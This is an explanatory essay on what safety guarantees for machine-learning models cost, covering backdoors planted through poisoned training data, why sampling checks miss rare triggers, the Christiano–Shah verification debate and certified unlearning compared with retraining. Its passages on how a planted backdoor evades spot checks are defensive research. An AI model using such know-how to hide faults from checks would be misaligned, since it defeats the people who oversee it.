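# When a safety guarantee for every possible model costs as much as retraining

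## What a guarantee promises and what its cost is compared with

A safety guarantee for a machine-learning model is a statement, backed by a proof or by a test with a known chance of error, that the model will not behave in some specified bad way. Most methods engineers use to find bad behaviour provide no such guarantee. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, testing and simulation give no formal guarantee. Formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets a written requirement) gives one but is hard to apply to large systems, and statistical methods give guarantees that hold only with some probability. The cost of a guarantee depends heavily on how much it covers.

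Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse transfers based on forty yes-or-no facts about each one. The bank trained the model on 10 million past cases, then learned that a contractor who prepared some of them was dishonest. The model may therefore contain a backdoor, which means that it is accurate on average but behaves as an adversary chose on selected inputs. The bank can repair the model to remove the contractor's influence, check it and keep it if the check finds nothing, or discard it and train another on data it trusts. Retraining is expensive, but the bank knows roughly what it will pay and what it will get. A repair or a check has to cost less than retraining to be worth much, and whether it can depends on exactly what the bank wants guaranteed.

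### Models, inputs and distributions

A simplified version of the bank's model takes three yes-or-no facts about each transfer, so it has only eight possible inputs. The bank's rule is to refuse any transfer with two or more warning signs.

| Large sum | New account | Foreign recipient | Rule | Model | Share of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | approve | 60% |
| no | no | yes | approve | approve | 12% |
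| no | yes | no | approve | approve | 12% |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve | 10% |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | refuse | 3% |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | refuse | 2% |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse | 0.9% |
| yes | yes | yes | refuse | approve | 0.1% |

A promise over *inputs* would be that the model gives the right answer on every row. This is false here because the model gets the last row wrong. It is also awkward to establish from the model's answers alone. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer approve or refuse on eight inputs, and if the model could be any of these 256 classifiers, someone who has seen right answers on seven rows still knows nothing about the eighth.

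A promise over *distributions* concerns how often errors occur when inputs arrive with certain frequencies. With the frequencies in the table, the model errs on one transfer in a thousand, which meets a distribution-specific guarantee of 99% accuracy. At a branch where a fifth of all transfers have all three warning signs, the same model's error rate is 20%. A bank that wants one fixed model to have low error under every distribution needs it to be correct on every input, because one possible distribution puts all its weight on the last row.

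A promise over all distributions can also allow the procedure to draw samples from the distribution in question. Suppose a clerk draws 59 transfers from a branch's stream and confirms that the model's answer on each is correct. If the model errs on 5% or more of that stream, the chance that all 59 answers are correct is at most 0.95⁵⁹, a little under 5%. The calculation doesn't depend on the makeup of the stream, so the promise is distribution-free, meaning it holds for every unknown input distribution. The promise is also weak, because with the frequencies in the table, the clerk would miss the backdoor about 94 times in 100.

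*Starting models are* the models given to a repair or checking procedure. Suppose a repair service promises to return a classifier that follows the rule, whichever of the 256 classifiers it receives. It must examine or overwrite all eight answers, which for such a small classifier is the same as building a new one. If the service accepts only classifiers with exactly one wrong answer, it needs at most seven queries, because if seven answers are right, the eighth must be wrong. If it accepts only classifiers whose one possible fault is in the last row, it needs one query. The repaired classifier is equally good in all three cases, but the number of answers the service must examine or overwrite depends on which starting models it has to handle.

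A uniform guarantee holds for every member of a stated set, and many real proposals are uniform over one set but not another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, wants to estimate how often a network's outputs would be catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) centres on the conjecture that, for every setting of a network's parameters, there is an explanation about as long as the parameters that lets an estimator work out the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The conjecture is uniform over starting models, including any chosen to be as awkward as possible, but not over inputs, because the quantity estimated is an average over them. ARC also has a weaker version that requires this performance only over random instances of an architecture.

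Some sets are too large for any guarantee to cover. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, gives the example of an agent that must never cause a catastrophe, where an oracle decides what counts as one. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only what the agent observes, then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. No agent is therefore safe in every environment. The problem becomes solvable only if the environments are limited or the oracle judges the agent's actions as well as the outcomes.

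### What to count, and the two baselines

The cost of a guarantee can be measured in several units. A *query* is one run of the model on an input the checker chooses. A *labelled sample* is an input drawn from the distribution, together with its correct answer. A *gradient step* is one small change to the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error on some samples. *Total computation* is the number of arithmetic operations, which covers all of these except the effort of getting the data. Which unit matters most depends on the setting. A hospital, for example, may have spare computers but very few labelled scans. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, a theoretical paper on checking the work of a party that has trained a model, treats access to the data distribution as the critical resource. A procedure can use little of one resource but too much of another, so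 any claim that a guarantee is practical should specify the unit.

The two natural baselines for the cost of a guarantee are retraining and an exhaustive check. *Retraining cost* is the least data or computation needed to train an equally good model from scratch. It may be well below what the developer originally used if methods have improved since. An *exhaustive check* evaluates the model on every input in its domain. If n yes-or-no facts describe each input, there are N = 2ⁿ inputs, so each additional fact doubles the number of evaluations.

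As a rule of thumb, a gradient step on one sample takes about as much computation as three queries, because it runs the network forward once and then does roughly two runs' worth of work to compute the adjustment. Retraining the bank's model with one pass over 10 million cases therefore takes about as much computation as 30 million queries. An exhaustive check over forty facts takes 2⁴⁰ queries, or about 1.1 trillion, roughly 37,000 times the computation of retraining. If the model had used only twenty facts, the check would have taken about a million queries, under 4% of the computation of retraining, and the bank should have run it. Nobody can run an exhaustive check on a language model, because its inputs are long strings of text.

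Given a rule to check against, an exhaustive check settles what the model does on every input. Retraining removes the contractor but does not address honest mistakes in the new model, so a check that costs more than retraining might still be worth the money. In one version of ARC's conjecture, an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes about as long as the training does. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100% and calls it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

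### Worst case, minimax and average

The amount of work a procedure does usually depends on its input. Insertion sort, which slots each item into place among those already sorted, makes 999 comparisons on a list of 1,000 names that is already in order and 499,500 on one in reverse order. The larger number is its worst-case cost. Its average-case cost, if all orderings are equally likely, is about 250,000. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then combines them, never makes more than 8,977 comparisons on a list of the same length.

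The *minimax* cost is the worst-case cost of the best possible procedure. For these 1,000 names it is at least 8,530 comparisons, because fewer cannot distinguish all the possible orderings, and at most 8,977, the worst case for merge sort. Claims that a guarantee "must" cost as much as retraining are claims about minimax cost. They mean that every procedure has a cost that high on some starting model, input or distribution. They don't establish how common such cases are, and a developer whose models are never among them may face a far lower cost.

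Average-case cost captures that hope, but someone has to choose a distribution to average over and defend the choice. The lecture notes for *CS264*, a course on alternatives to worst-case analysis, illustrate this with two rules for deciding which page a computer should drop from its fast memory. One drops the page that arrived earliest, and the other drops the page that has gone unused for longest. Each beats the other on some sequences of requests. Programmers prefer the second because real programs tend to return to what they used recently, but only a model of the data that includes this pattern can justify the preference. One compromise, suggested by a commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, is to use quantiles, such as the delay that 99% of a website's requests stay under, which engineers measure all the time and theorists seldom estimate. Another is instance-optimality,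 which requires a procedure's cost on every input to be at most a constant factor times that of any correct algorithm on the same input.

Averages hide rare failures, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The speaker in the talk *Low probability estimation* imagines a budget of a billion runs of a model. If the probability of catastrophe is below one in a billion, random sampling may well never produce an example, but a shift in the inputs after deployment can make the same failure much more likely. Knowing how the model works can reduce the number of runs needed. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the joint probability, 10⁻¹⁸, by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply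 them, which takes about 3 million runs in all. ARC admits that the example is artificially neat, and the saving is lost if independence is only assumed. An adversary who planted the fault, for example, might well have made the three conditions occur together.

### When a repaired model counts as good as new

Training starts from random initial parameters and uses the data in a random order, so retraining twice gives two different models. Since there is no single retrained model for a repair to reproduce, the usual requirement is that repair and retraining have nearly the same distribution over the resulting models.

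Two distributions P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

Suppose 10% of retrained models wrongly approve the transfer in the last row of the table, and 12% of repaired models do. Take ε = 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105, and δ = 0.01. The bound allows 1.105 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.1205, and the repair passes, barely. With δ = 0.001 the bound is 0.1115 and the repair fails. (The other inequality, and both inequalities for the event that the model correctly refuses, hold easily with these numbers.)

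The factor e^ε limits only relative changes in probability, so it allows no increase for an event that never happens under retraining. After repair, such an event can still happen with probability up to δ. With δ = 0.01, one repaired model in a hundred could carry a backdoor that no retrained model has, so δ should be very small. The guarantee compares repair with retraining, however good or bad retraining is. If one retrained model in ten is faulty, a perfect repair by this definition is also faulty one time in ten.

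### How much data retraining needs

The number of labelled samples needed for retraining depends on how flexible the class of possible models is. For classifiers, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (V), named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Consider classifiers that draw a straight line in the plane and call one side positive and the other negative. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways, and some line produces each labelling. No set of four points has this property. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can make the inner point positive and the outer three negative. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can make one pair of opposite corners positive and the other pair negative,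 because the diagonals cross. If three of the points lie on one line, no classifier can give the middle one the opposite label to its two neighbours. So V = 3 for lines in the plane, and V = n + 1 for the corresponding classifiers with n input coordinates.

When some classifier in the class is perfect, the number of labelled samples needed to learn under any distribution grows roughly as V divided by the tolerated error. Lines in the plane at 1% error thus need hundreds of samples, up to constants and logarithms. When no classifier is perfect, the number grows as V divided by the square of the error. The class of all 256 classifiers on eight inputs can label all eight points in every way, so V = N = 8. In a class with no structure like this one, learning the model requires seeing roughly the whole table, so the two yardsticks agree. Checking far fewer than N inputs, or repairing a model with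 far fewer than V labelled samples, is possible only with structure or a weaker guarantee. A property tester, for instance, only has to distinguish objects that have a property from objects that are far from having it.

### The argument among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, were arguing about these costs before 2020. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, published an essay called "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance". He thought good average behaviour on the training distribution was not enough, because a single failure by a powerful system might do irreversible damage. Searching for inputs that cause failure may miss some. One could rule out failure by listing every input and showing that each is harmless, but the list would be exponentially long. Christiano hoped that proofs could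 shorten it.

Rohin Shah was doubtful because, he wrote in January 2019, verification methods mostly assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas in Christiano's scheme the specification is a strong overseer whose every judgement takes substantial resources. Christiano replied in the comments under the essay that if the overseer needs somewhat more resources than the model, verification should need only somewhat more as well. Shah then said his intuition was that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment gets more complex. He allowed that the gap would narrow if training already covered everything the environment could do, mostly because training would then take so many more queries.

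Christiano did not think this was true in general. The property might be easy to satisfy, for example because a random model has it, or because some model near any given model has it, while the behaviour being trained is hard enough to use almost all of the model's capacity. Then verification might not add much. Shah agreed that his intuition was not always right and so was not a clear obstruction. Neither of them offered a bound. But Christiano's "near any given model" condition is strong, because it must hold for every starting model. Even where it does, someone still has to find the nearby model and show that it has the property.

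A later post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues against the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The defence given in the discussion is that checking is hard because the checker must be right for all possible inputs, some of which an adversary may have picked. The inputs here are whole programs, so in the terms used above this is a promise over starting models. One commenter objected that this makes the comparison lopsided, since the writer needs only one program and the checker must deal with all of them.

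The other side's best reply was that a customer need not accept arbitrary programs. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the customer can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. And although a security hole may be very hard to find, it is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This helps with delegating work to AI systems. But another commenter noticed that however many real holes a helper reports, the reports never justify concluding that none remain.

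John Wentworth took up the same dispute in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), where he guessed that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy. Some readers rightly objected that "easier than generation" and "easy" are different claims. "Easier than generation" compares the work of checking something with the work of making it, which for a model is training, while "easy" makes no comparison. Wentworth replied that he didn't need most properties to be hard to check, only one that our survival depended on.

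## Why a repair that works from every starting model must cost as much as training

The bank with the dishonest contractor wants to remove the influence of his records without training a new model. This is *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain data. The records to be removed are the *forget set*, and the rest are the *retain set*. Unlearning is expected to take less computation than retraining, but most or all of that saving disappears if the repair must carry the same guarantee for every starting model. The saving is expected because the old model has already learned most of what it can from the retain set. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024) argues that training from the old model should reach the retrained model in fewer steps than training from random weights, since the old model is usually much closer to it.

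### Noisy fine-tuning

The clearest example is noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. Earlier certificates relied on assumptions that neural networks seldom meet, such as that the training error is a smooth or convex function of the weights. Noisy fine-tuning needs no such assumption. It treats the network's d weights as one vector, whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares, and proceeds as follows.

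1. Clip the weights. If the vector is longer than a limit C₀, scale it down to length C₀. With C₀ = 20, a vector of length 50 has every weight multiplied by 0.4.
2. Take one gradient step on a batch from the retain set. Clip the gradient to length C₁ first, so that no step can move the weights far, and shrink all the weights by a small fraction (engineers call this weight decay).
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to every weight.
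4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run T times, where T comes from a formula and not from watching the model.

If x̂ is the starting model, g the gradient, γ the step size, λ the strength of the weight decay and ξ the noise, with standard deviation σ, the procedure is

x₀ = clip(x̂, C₀), xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · (clip(gₜ, C₁) + λxₜ) + ξₜ₊₁.

Engineers can then keep training on the retain set without noise. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because applying the same processing to two nearly indistinguishable outputs cannot make them easier to tell apart.

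The certificate rests on a calculation about distance. After clipping, any two starting models are at most 2C₀ apart. Gaussian noise around two points hides which point it came from if the gap between them is small compared with σ, and the measure of distinguishability in the proof grows with the square of the gap. Hiding a gap G all at once therefore costs an amount proportional to G². Hiding it in T equal parts costs T × (G/T)² = G²/T, so a hundred steps need only a hundredth of the noise variance at each step. There is a limit to this, since the gradients at the two models may point in opposite directions, and each step can then widen the gap by up to 2γC₁. Without weight decay, Koloskova and colleagues show that enough noise is

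σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T),

which is smallest when T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, that is 200 steps.

These formulas do not include the starting model's weights. Koloskova and colleagues define unlearning by comparing the repair's outputs from two particular starting models, one trained on all the data and one trained on the retain set. But the only fact about these two models that their proof uses is that clipping has brought them within 2C₀ of each other. The proof therefore shows that the outputs from *any* two starting models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, even if one is fully trained and the other is random.

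### From a universal repair to a training method

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, worked out what follows from this. Fix a level of accuracy that counts as good, and let "failure" mean that the repair returns a model below it. Failure is an event like any other, so the certificate applies to it:

P(failure from random weights) ≤ e^ε · P(failure from the trained model) + δ.

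Suppose the bank's repair fails 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^0.5 is about 1.649, the same repair started from random weights fails at most 1.649 × 0.05 + 0.00001 of the time, or about 8.2%. The repair is therefore a training method, because in T steps, using only the retain set, it turns random weights into a good model at least 91% of the time. If T were far below the minimum number of steps needed to retrain, the bank could train in fewer steps than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

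Dolgova and Stich end the inequality with 2δ, but one δ is enough. Their proof applies the certificate to the failure event, which already gives the bound above, and then applies it again to the set of outcomes that the repair could never produce from the trained model. The failure event includes any failures in that set, so the second application is unnecessary. With the bank's numbers, the extra δ would change the answer by a thousandth of a percentage point.

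The same reasoning applies to other resources. If a repair reads m labelled records from the retain set, running it from random weights gives a learning method that needs m labelled records. For the repair to work under every distribution, m must therefore grow with the VC dimension, as it must for any learner. This claim about records is an inference from Dolgova and Stich's argument, which they state in terms of the number of steps. They do remark that the argument also applies to total computation or wall-clock time, provided that these don't depend on the model's weights.

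A repair that doesn't use the retain set would have to turn random weights and the contractor's records into a model that judges honest transfers well, which in general it can't do however much computation it uses. Two papers reach related limits without assuming a certificate over random weights. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, consider a learner that sets a threshold at its lowest positive example. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 90. Both give a threshold of 3. After the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 5 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. A repair that receives only the old threshold and the deleted example has the same information in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

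In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study repairs that use only gradients from the forget set, usually to make the model worse on it. They prove, for a simple linear model, that this kind of repair makes the predictions of two copies trained on the same datasets in opposite orders diverge exponentially fast, so at most one copy can stay close to the retrained model. They also trained language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders and applied identical repairs. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% with the order. They explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set, so their result doesn't apply to noisy fine-tuning.

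### A repair that must work for every training algorithm

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, gives a short argument that such a repair must take as much compute as training. The argument doesn't depend on having a certificate that covers every pair of starting weights, as noisy fine-tuning does. It assumes only that the repair comes with a guarantee for every training algorithm, meaning that for each algorithm, the repaired model must be nearly indistinguishable from the output of some procedure that never saw the forget set.

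Take any ordinary training algorithm A and pick a record that is not in the bank's data. Now define a perverse algorithm B. If that record is present, B returns a dummy model with every weight set to zero, and otherwise it does exactly what A does. The guarantee has to cover B too. Consider two requests:

- The bank trains with B on its real data, gets A's model, and asks the repair to remove the contractor's records.
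- The bank adds the extra record, trains with B, gets the dummy, and asks the repair to remove the contractor's records and the extra one.

The retain set is the same in both cases, so both repaired models must be close to the same reference and hence to each other. The repair therefore does about as well from an untrained model as from A's model. Comparing the two repaired models through the reference uses the guarantee twice, which doubles ε. In the bank's example, the 5% failure rate becomes at most e¹ × 5%, or about 13.6%, plus a few hundred-thousandths for δ.

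Gunn concludes that an unlearning method whose proof ignores how the model was trained can do no better than retraining. He writes that published methods with such proofs, including noisy fine-tuning, are "essentially re-training in disguise" where their proofs apply. He explains that their certificates do not contradict his result because they prove that the data's influence is gone, but not that the model still works.

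### How firm the conclusion is

Dolgova and Stich call their result a "structural tension" rather than a strict impossibility, mainly because the probability of success drops slightly. The repair succeeds 95% of the time from the trained model but is guaranteed to succeed only about 92% of the time from random weights. Retraining might conceivably take much less work if 92% is enough, and then T could be well below the work needed to retrain with 95% reliability.

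For accuracy, though, the bank can easily close this gap by running the procedure twice from fresh random weights, measuring both models on records it has set aside, and keeping the better one. Both runs fail with probability at most 0.082², or about 0.7%. So 2T steps and two quick measurements produce a good model with more than 95% reliability, and T must be at least about half the number of steps retraining takes. The table repeats this calculation for other values of ε, with δ = 0.00001 and the repair still failing 5% of the time from the trained model.

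| ε | Failure from random weights, at most | Runs that ensure 95% success | Least possible cost of repair, as a share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 37% | 4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 62 | 1/62 |

In the last row, the inequality for failure gives a useless bound of more than 100%. Applying the certificate to success instead shows that the repair succeeds from random weights at least 0.95/e³, or 4.7%, of the time. A loose certificate allows a repair that takes much less compute than training, but it also guarantees little. At ε = 10, something that happens to one reference model in 22,000 could happen to almost every repaired one.

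The assumption that T doesn't depend on the weights matters more. Suppose the bank's engineers drop the formula and stop when the model reaches 95% accuracy on held-out records. This might take a hundred steps from the old model and a million from random weights. Both runs end with a good model, and there is no contradiction, because the certificate limits differences between outputs, not running times. Whether a useful guarantee can be built on running times that depend on the starting model is a separate problem.

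The argument also depends on the certificate covering random weights as a starting model. The definition of unlearning doesn't require this, and Dolgova and Stich attribute the amount of computation to a proof that covers more starting models than it has to. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already run into the same problem in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their guarantee showed no advantage over retraining if they assumed that the two starting models could be as far apart as the method allowed. Both papers therefore calibrate the noise to starting models that are known to be close together.

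The conclusion is also limited because nobody knows the minimum compute needed to retrain a large network. Engineers can measure only the compute used by their own methods. A universal repair could therefore use less compute than ordinary retraining, which would mean that ordinary retraining was not the most efficient way to train.

This may be what happened in the experiments of Koloskova and colleagues. They trained a network with 20,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then removed a random tenth of the data with ε = 1. Retraining took 18 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy and 30 to reach 50%. Noisy fine-tuning followed by ordinary training took 10 and 23. By the reduction, the same procedure started from random weights should save most of those passes too.

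This matters in practice for one of their baselines, which clips the weights, adds noise once and then trains normally. In every setting they list for it, the noise in each weight had a standard deviation almost ten times the maximum length of the entire clipped vector. With 20,000 weights, the noise was more than a thousand times as long as the clipped vector. Very little of the old training can have survived, yet this baseline reached 40% accuracy in 12 passes, while retraining took 18. Most likely, the retraining run was slower than it needed to be, perhaps because of how its weights were initialised or because Koloskova and colleagues tuned the other methods more closely to each budget. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, they used a network whose early layers had been trained on public data, and the saving was small, with 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60%.

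The reduction suggests where to look for ways to save computation. A fast repair method with a running time set in advance, a tight certificate for every starting model and a useful result would also be a fast new way to train models. Engineers already have strong commercial reasons to find faster training methods, so it would be surprising if a repair method provided one that was a hundred times faster.

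### Safety is free if the model need not be useful

The reduction depends on the repaired model performing its task well. Without that condition, a repair can take far less computation than training. For example, the bank's repair service could ignore the model it receives and return one that refuses every transfer. The output would be the same for every starting model, so the outputs would be (0, 0)-indistinguishable, which is the best certificate possible. The new model would retain nothing from the contractor's records and would never approve a fraudulent transfer, on any input or under any distribution. Producing it would require no training. But it would be wrong about 94% of transfers at the frequencies in the bank's table of eight inputs.

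A chatbot that answers every request with the same refusal is also safe, if the worry is that it will help someone do harm. This approach works only when some fixed output is always safe. A model that controls an insulin pump has no such output, because both giving insulin and withholding it can kill.

A repair that always returns the same refuser satisfies the usual definition of unlearning. As Koloskova and colleagues apply it, the definition compares a repaired model with a *repaired* retrained model, and here both are the refuser. Comparing with ordinary retrained models would rule this repair out, since those are accurate. Radić and colleagues point out the problem and add a separate condition: if asked to forget nothing, the repair must return a model close to the one it received. Dolgova and Stich likewise note that the certificate for noisy fine-tuning covers indistinguishability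 "but not high utility".

Real methods can approach this extreme. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it. The certificate remained valid despite this loss of accuracy. The method adds noise to every weight at every step, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping caps the length of each gradient. In a network with millions of weights, the noise is therefore much larger than the gradient.

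The compute needed for a universal repair therefore depends on how useful the repaired model has to be. In experiments by Koloskova and colleagues, retraining took 6 passes through the data to reach 30% accuracy and 30 passes to reach 50%. If those were the fewest passes possible, a universal repair that only had to reach 30% could take about a fifth of the compute of one that had to reach 50%.

### Removing a trait instead of data

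Developers often want to remove a behaviour that they can't trace to particular training records, such as flattering users or responding to a backdoor of unknown origin. Dolgova and Stich write only about data, so what follows is an inference from their argument. It depends on exactly what the repair guarantees, because two guarantees that sound alike require very different amounts of computation.

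The stronger guarantee is that *the output is indistinguishable from a clean reference*. The reference is a fixed distribution over models, such as the models produced by training on data the developer trusts. A repair that meets this guarantee from every starting model also meets it from random weights. Suppose 5% of reference models fall short of the required accuracy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, at most 8.2% of models repaired from random weights fall short, so the repair also works as a training method. On the same assumptions as before, its cost can't be far below the cost of training, and it needs enough trusted data to train on.

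The argument requires a fixed reference. A developer might instead ask for "this model as it would have been without the trait", which is a different reference for each starting model. If the starting model has random weights, its reference could be other random weights. A repair could satisfy the guarantee by returning those, so the guarantee would not imply that the repair takes as much compute as training.

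The weaker guarantee is only that the output is safe, meaning it lacks the trait, and is otherwise about as accurate as the starting model. From random weights, such a repair may return something useless, because the starting model was useless too. The reduction therefore sets no minimum on the computation needed. In the bank's table of eight inputs, suppose the trait is approving a transfer that has all three warning signs. The repair can overwrite that answer with "refuse" and leave the other seven alone. This works for all 256 classifiers, takes one change, and never makes a classifier less accurate. But the outputs are easy to tell apart, because each keeps seven of its starting classifier's eight answers.

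Christiano had this situation in mind when he suggested to Shah that a safe model might lie near any given model. In the bank's example there is a safe model nearby because someone has said exactly which answer is unacceptable. If the contractor had planted his backdoor in another row, overwriting the last row would not have removed it.

The main reason to want the stronger guarantee is that it covers traits nobody has thought of. If one clean reference model in a million has some trait, at most about 12 repaired models in a million have it, and δ accounts for nearly all of that limit. The developer doesn't have to name the trait or know how to test for it. A developer who can achieve only the weaker guarantee has to specify the trait or find a repair that removes a whole class of traits, whichever one is present.

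## How much is saved when the starting model is close to the target

The argument from random weights applies only if the certificate covers random weights, and the bank would never ask a repair service to fix those. If the bank's model is close to the one it would have got without the contractor's records, a certificate that covers only those two models needs less noise and fewer steps. The saving depends mostly on how close the two models are and how accurate the repaired one has to be.

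### Measuring the distance

Noisy fine-tuning adds enough noise to hide a gap of 2C₀, the furthest apart that two clipped models can be. Dolgova and Stich drop the clipping of the starting model. In place of 2C₀ they use Δ(ρ), the smallest distance that satisfies

P(‖x̂ − x̂′‖ ≤ Δ(ρ)) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where x̂ is the model trained on all the data, x̂′ is the model trained on the retain set, and ρ is a small probability of failure.

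Two training runs can end far apart even on identical data. But the certificate compares only the distributions of models, so the proof can pair each full-data run with a retraining run that uses the same random choices, which Dolgova and Stich call a coupling. The paired runs start from the same weights and process the data in the same order, differing only where a forgotten record would have appeared.

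In the previous section's example, C₀ was 20, the gradient limit was 10, the step size was 0.01, and the noisy phase took 200 steps. If the paired models are within 0.4 of each other, 0.2 replaces C₀. The same formulas then give two steps, and the noise at each step has a tenth of the standard deviation it had before.

The failure probability ρ also matters. Dolgova and Stich state their certificate on the condition that the two models are within Δ(ρ). With probability ρ the models may be further apart, and the certificate then gives no guarantee, so removing the condition means adding ρ to δ. In most of the paper's experiments δ is 0.00001, so ρ should be about that small too.

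Dolgova and Stich estimated Δ(ρ) from ten pairs of training runs. Suppose they had used the largest of the ten distances. Even if 26% of all pairs were further apart than that, ten pairs would all fall within it about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Ten pairs therefore can't rule out a ρ of 25%, and getting ρ down to 0.00001 this way would take about 300,000 pairs. A proof could do better, but they know of proofs only for special cases, such as convex losses and some shallow networks.

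### Adding noise to one block at a time

The second change is to add noise to only one part of the weight space at a time. Noise of standard deviation σ on all d weights moves the model by about σ√d at each step. Dolgova and Stich instead split the space into k blocks at right angles to each other. They run noisy fine-tuning on each block in turn, with the others frozen, and finish with ordinary training on all the weights.

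With k blocks, each step now moves the model by about σ√(d/k), so using four blocks halves the disturbance per step. The blocks share the privacy budget, but each contains only part of the gap between the two models, so the noise per weight can stay the same. Since the total noise is not reduced, the advantage is probably that training on later blocks can make up for some of the damage to earlier ones.

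The clearest test is on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because there both methods used the measured distance and differed only in the use of blocks. After every example of the digit 5 was removed with ε = 75, test accuracy was 14% for the standard method, 88% for the block-wise method and 89% for retraining.

With four blocks and ε = 50, the CIFAR-10 classifier that fell below 20% accuracy under the standard method dropped to 42% during the noisy phase and recovered to 90%. With ε = 30, it dropped to 21% and recovered to 89%. The classifier had started from publicly available weights, so some of the recovery may come from what it had learned before it was trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training from those public weights for the same 1,000 or so steps would be a good way to check this.

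The largest saving came from deleting one whole class of CIFAR-10 images. The block-wise method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46.4 minutes. Dolgova and Stich repeated this for each of the ten classes, with similar results.

That is about 55 times faster, but the certificate guarantees almost nothing. The settings listed for these CIFAR-10 deletions include ε = 165,000, and the certificate lets probabilities grow by a factor of up to e^ε, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Even ε = 30 would allow an outcome that happens to one reference model in ten trillion to happen to every repaired model. The evidence that the class is gone comes from tests on the repaired model. It misclassified every deleted image, and an attack designed to recognise training examples did not recognise any of them. Methods with no certificate also passed these tests.

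### What the calibration costs

Ten pairs require twenty training runs. If each run takes as long as retraining did in the class-deletion experiment, calibration takes about 15 hours and each later repair saves about 45 minutes. The developer therefore saves time overall starting with the 21st deletion. For a single deletion, retraining is much faster.

The developer can reuse the calibration for deletions of the same kind, but Dolgova and Stich say the estimate needs redoing if the kind of deletion changes substantially. On MNIST, they used a distance of 0.5 for removing a random tenth of the data and 3 for removing a class.

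If the estimated distance turns out to be too small, the developer doesn't have to repeat the repair. The repair steps don't depend on the true distance, so the developer can keep the repaired model and recalculate ε. With δ = 0.00001 and a true distance twice the estimate, the formula raises ε from 1 to about 2, or from 50 to about 140. A developer who used the MNIST figure for random deletions when removing a class would underestimate the distance by a factor of six, and an ε of 50 would become about 890.

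The bank has a harder problem, because its contractor chose which records to falsify. Training runs that leave out random records don't measure how far a dishonest person could have moved the model.

### The ratio of repair time to retraining time

For some simple models, researchers can prove how far the starting model is from the target instead of measuring it. *When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a proof to compare the best possible repair with the best possible retraining. Its measure, the unlearning complexity ratio, is the worst-case number of records the repair must sample divided by the worst-case number retraining must sample.

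The analysis assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature at least µ everywhere), so there is a single best model, and that no record's gradient is longer than L. Neither assumption holds for most neural networks. The repair starts at the exact best model for all the data and is allowed to sample only from the retain set.

Let r be the fraction of the data to be forgotten. At the bottom of the bowl the gradients cancel:

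(1 − r) × (average gradient on the retain set) + r × (average gradient on the forget set) = 0.

The average gradient on the retain set is therefore at most wL, where w = r/(1 − r). Since the gradient grows by at least µ for each unit of distance from the best model, the retrained model is at most wL/µ from the starting model. If the bank forgets 1% of its data, this bound is about 2% of the radius of the region that Van Waerebeke and colleagues search for models.

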